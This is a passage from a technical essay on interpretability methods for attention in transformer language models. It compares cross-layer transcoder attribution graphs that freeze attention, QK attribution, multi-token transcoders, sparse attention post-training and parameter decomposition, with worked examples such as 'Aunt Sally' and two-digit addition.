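Here a_l holds the strengths of the features that read at layer l, and ŷ_l approximates that layer's MLP output. The function σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make ŷ_l match the real MLP output at each layer while keeping few features active.

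To explain one prediction on one prompt, they then build an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, along with the number by which each normalisation step divides. Both stay fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT's features.
3. At each layer and position they add an error node, which holds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version.
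4. They calculate how strongly each active feature, error node and token vector affects each later feature and the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
5. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the prediction. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is a_s w_st, where a_s is the strength of the source. The weight w_st is the sum over all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and through the heads' OV circuits. Suppose s has strength 2 and sits at an earlier word, and a head gives that word an attention weight of 0.9. If the OV circuit turns the source's vector into one whose dot product with the target's reading direction is 1.5, the edge is 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.7. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 0.3, its value before the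 threshold is 3.

Edges add up like this because steps 1 and 2 removed every nonlinear function except the thresholds inside the features. The 0.9 is a constant in the calculation, and the graph doesn't explain it.

### A division of labour by design

This procedure assumes the linearity claim. In an attribution graph, attention can only carry and re-encode information, and anything nonlinear has to happen in a feature that stands in for part of an MLP. The method can only produce graphs in which attention moves information and MLPs compute, so such a graph is not evidence that the model works this way.

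When attention patterns are frozen, the graph can lack an edge from an input that the result depends on. For the head that computed a AND b by letting b control its attention to a, the graph for a = 1 and b = 1 would have an edge from a to the result but none from b.

Something similar may happen in a real graph. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word matters mainly by affecting attention patterns.

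Frozen attention also affects how to read their account of addition. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph contains features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the model needs these intermediate "lookup table" features because no feature can detect a general property like "the sum is 5" in one step. This is the same limit on sums that kept a head with a fixed pattern from telling whether two nationalities match. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5.

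The argument is valid only if the attention patterns don't change with the digits. In the Clock algorithm for modular addition they do change, which is how attention multiplies. Ameisen and colleagues checked the lookup features by intervention. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 one would expect from 6 and 6. The features clearly matter, but the researchers held attention fixed here too, so the tests can't show whether attention patterns also do some of the arithmetic.

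### How closely the replacement matches

The full replacement model uses the CLT in place of the MLPs and runs attention as usual, with no freezing or error nodes. With a 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This CLT had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a 30-million-feature CLT had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

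Adding the error nodes and frozen attention guarantees that the replacement's output matches the original exactly, so the match doesn't measure the replacement's quality. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past one. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

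Newer CLTs still leave much of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best one left 27.1% unexplained with 360 features active per token. One with the same type of threshold as Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs left 32.2% unexplained with 452. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the CLT use more features for the difficult layers lowered the unexplained share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

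Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens with extremely long vectors from training and testing, and almost all of these were the first token of a text. In other models, early MLPs create the attention sink at this position. The scores therefore don't cover a position where MLPs may have a large effect on attention.

### What was copied, but not why

The clearest failure comes from the simple prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features for "Sally" at the earlier mention to the output and to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

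Elhage and colleagues had already explained such copying with induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could count as a step backwards here. They report many cases where fixed attention patterns make their graphs "essentially useless", including the multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

The prompts chosen for the main examples were ones where attention was not central to the computation. That is sensible for demonstrating a new method, but it makes the published graphs a poor sample for judging how often attention patterns matter.

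Kamath and colleagues later used QK attribution to fill in the missing steps for "Aunt Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the previous word because features for first names pair with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads record that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

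To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. An intervention that freezes all attention would hide this compensation.

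### Head loadings and checkpoints

QK attribution explains the attention score of a given head, so using it to explain an edge requires knowing which heads carry that edge. These heads are hard to identify in a CLT graph because an edge can span many layers and pass through several heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes through each layer, one through each head and one directly along the residual stream. Across five layers, that makes 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible paths, without counting the different positions a path could pass through.

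Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. Each edge has three parts, which pass through the attention layer, the MLP and the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over the heads of one layer. Each head's share, called its head loading, is the product of the strengths of the two features, the head's attention weight, and how much of the target feature its OV circuit writes when it reads the source feature. They used the same product to find the heads that turn "small" into "large".

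Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.1 has a loading of 0.18, while one with a weight of 0.4 and a factor of 1 has a loading of 0.8. The second head matters more for this edge, although it attends to the source less.

The checkpoints make attention easier to trace but MLPs harder. A CLT replaces the MLPs' nonlinear functions, while an autoencoder only describes the residual stream before and after them. Edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so their values may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that avoid this problem, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

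### Building substitutes for attention

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested those alternatives in *Progress on Attention*, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The simplest method trains sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, as Kissane and colleagues had done, and adds the autoencoders' features to a CLT graph. The graph then shows the layer and position at which attention acted. Jermyn and colleagues found this only moderately useful, because one could often guess the new features from the original graph.

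A more ambitious design, the attention replacement layer, could in principle also explain why heads attend where they do. The researchers trained a layer with a very large number of heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, with a penalty that kept each head's QK and OV circuits simple. Ideally, each head would then have one understandable role. Some heads seemed to perform induction or link specific words, but the results were always messy. Running so many heads efficiently was hard, and the researchers had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible penalties. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), another proposal from 2025, also replaces an attention layer with many simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time.

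Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multi-token transcoders, which keep the original attention patterns but can combine them. Each feature reads the stream at one position, moves to other positions, and writes a fixed vector there. Its movement follows a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns:

B_ij = Σ_h c_h A_ij^h

Here A_ij^h is the weight that head h gives to position j from position i, and each feature has its own coefficients c_h. If c_h is 0.5 for two heads that attend to a word with weights 0.8 and 0.4, the feature arrives with 0.6 of its original strength. The coefficients can also be negative. A common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so it may detect a change between them.

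Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of the 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Some others attended only to their own position, even when the transcoder had to reproduce only the attention layer's output. They see this as a sign that heads do some purely local computation. But a head that attends only to its own token applies a fixed matrix to that token's vector, which may only re-encode it.

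Another experiment tested whether single heads are the right units to study. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Attention features therefore often seem to be spread over several heads. They may also be spread over several layers, since an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. If this holds for other models, it may be wrong to ask whether a particular head moves information or computes, because the head may contribute only part of the operation.

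Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain them with "QK diagonalization", in which each query feature can interact with only one key feature. They added up the scores from all the pairs, applied softmax, and trained the result to match the real pattern. The simplest version could not match it closely with a reasonable number of features. Nearly all of its performance came from about a thousand induction features, however many others there were.

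### Making the model's own attention sparse

A different approach leaves the explanation method alone and retrains the model so that it is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of positions in a head a gate that is either open or closed. With query q_i and key k_j, the gate opens with probability

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−q_i · k_j))

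A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero after the softmax. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error near a chosen target. A head whose gates are all closed writes nothing, so it no longer needs an attention sink for its spare attention.

The method closed almost every gate. GPT-2, trained on passages of 64 tokens, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, trained on passages of 512 tokens, kept 0.44%. The target errors were slightly higher than the original ones, 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo. These differences correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%.

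Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's behaviour when it copied a letter, but only 9 in the sparse version. They also trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on both versions. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection from the features for "large" to the output "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads.

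They conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. In their experiments, GPT-2 did nearly as well with very few attention connections, but only after they retrained all its weights. The MLPs could have taken over some of attention's work during retraining, just as attention took over some of the MLP's work when Smithline and Mascioli divided up the MLP. A clear graph of the sparse model also doesn't explain the original, which may reach the same answer in another way.

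### One method for both kinds of layer

The two most recent approaches apply the same analysis to attention and MLPs, so neither has to assume that the two do different jobs. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) starts from Geva and colleagues' reading of an MLP as a key-value memory. In this account, both kinds of layer score a set of keys and add up the corresponding values, with one key per position in attention and one per neuron in an MLP.

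The UNPACK method starts with the logit of the predicted token and works backwards. In each layer it divides the credit for that logit among the values that contributed, then among the earlier components that raised the scores of the matching keys, until all the credit has reached the input tokens. This takes a single run of the model and no extra training. An earlier component can receive credit for influencing where a head attends, which isn't possible when attention is frozen.

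In GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues found that the right name received the most credit on 97% of prompts in the indirect object task. The method also recovered the three main connections between heads described by Wang and colleagues, including whether each one affected queries, keys or values. These are encouraging results on a circuit that was already well understood. However, the credit depends on choices that the model doesn't determine. The basic version holds the query fixed and assigns credit only through the keys, while another version divides it equally among queries, keys and values.

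Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method writes each weight matrix, whether it belongs to attention or an MLP, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. Training optimizes the subcomponents so that only a few matter on any given text. Removing the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, should then leave the output unchanged. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

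Splitting the query and key matrices in this way also splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. This resembles QK attribution, except that the pairs come from the weights rather than an autoencoder. One pair produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention in all of them, which supports Jermyn and colleagues' finding that attention features are spread across heads.

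Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the output only when it can pair with a word like "it" or "there" in the text. The pair detects phrases such as "there is", so the attention score combines information from two positions. This detection is crude because it can also pair a verb with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a division of labour much like the slogan's when the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Subcomponents of the first MLP respond to "princess" and mark it as female. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", using a query and key that are active on nearly every token. Removing the attention subcomponent that writes the result changes the top prediction to "his". This is only one prompt in a very small model, but it is better evidence for the slogan than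 a similar CLT graph would be, because the method could also have found attention that depended on the content of the text.

### Does the replacement use the same mechanism?

Bushnaq and colleagues work with weights partly because a transcoder has a different form from the MLP it replaces, so even a perfect match on every training example would not guarantee that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how a CLT could mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The CLT merged them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the CLT graph hides this interaction if it also happens in the original model.

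To measure such differences, they removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with those the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in its local replacement, which has error nodes and frozen attention. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the difference between them was already sizeable and grew considerably over further layers. Attention patterns were frozen in both models, so the test did not measure any differences that arise through attention.

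Finding features that look meaningful does not establish what a model computes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a study of sparse autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A feature that fits a verbal description may also play no part in what the model does, so Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims for features that researchers have tested by intervention.

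A small graph can also reproduce a prediction without fully explaining it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that together gave "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The princess lost", higher than the full model's 0.586. But when they switched some of the other subcomponents back on, choosing them to do the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005. They needed 150 subcomponents to get a graph that largely survived this test. They expect the same problem in many other methods that look for a small sufficient part of a model, though they didn't test attribution graphs from CLTs. Their own decomposition isn't fully robust either, because its output became very different from the original model's when they searched longer for damaging combinations.

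### Competition between positions

A complete account of every attention score would still leave the softmax to be explained. If "Sally" has a score of 4 and the only other word has a score of 0, "Sally" gets 98% of the attention. If the text also mentions another aunt whose name scores 4, "Sally" gets just under 50%, even though every contribution to its score is the same.

In UNPACK, Chen and colleagues measure a component's influence on a head by how much its contributions to the attention scores vary between positions, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. A component that adds 3 to every score therefore has no measured influence, while one that adds 3 at a single position does. This measure summarises how uneven a component's contributions are, but doesn't show which position lost attention to which.

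Distance complicates the competition further. If a text mentions two aunts, the model should probably repeat the more recent name, but Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work. Bushnaq and colleagues include distance in their measure of how strongly two subcomponents interact. One of their pairs directs attention to punctuation and line breaks and contributes to the scores of most heads in its layer, but some of those heads attend to these tokens from far away and others only from nearby. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other pairs may outweigh this one in some heads, but they haven't identified which ones.
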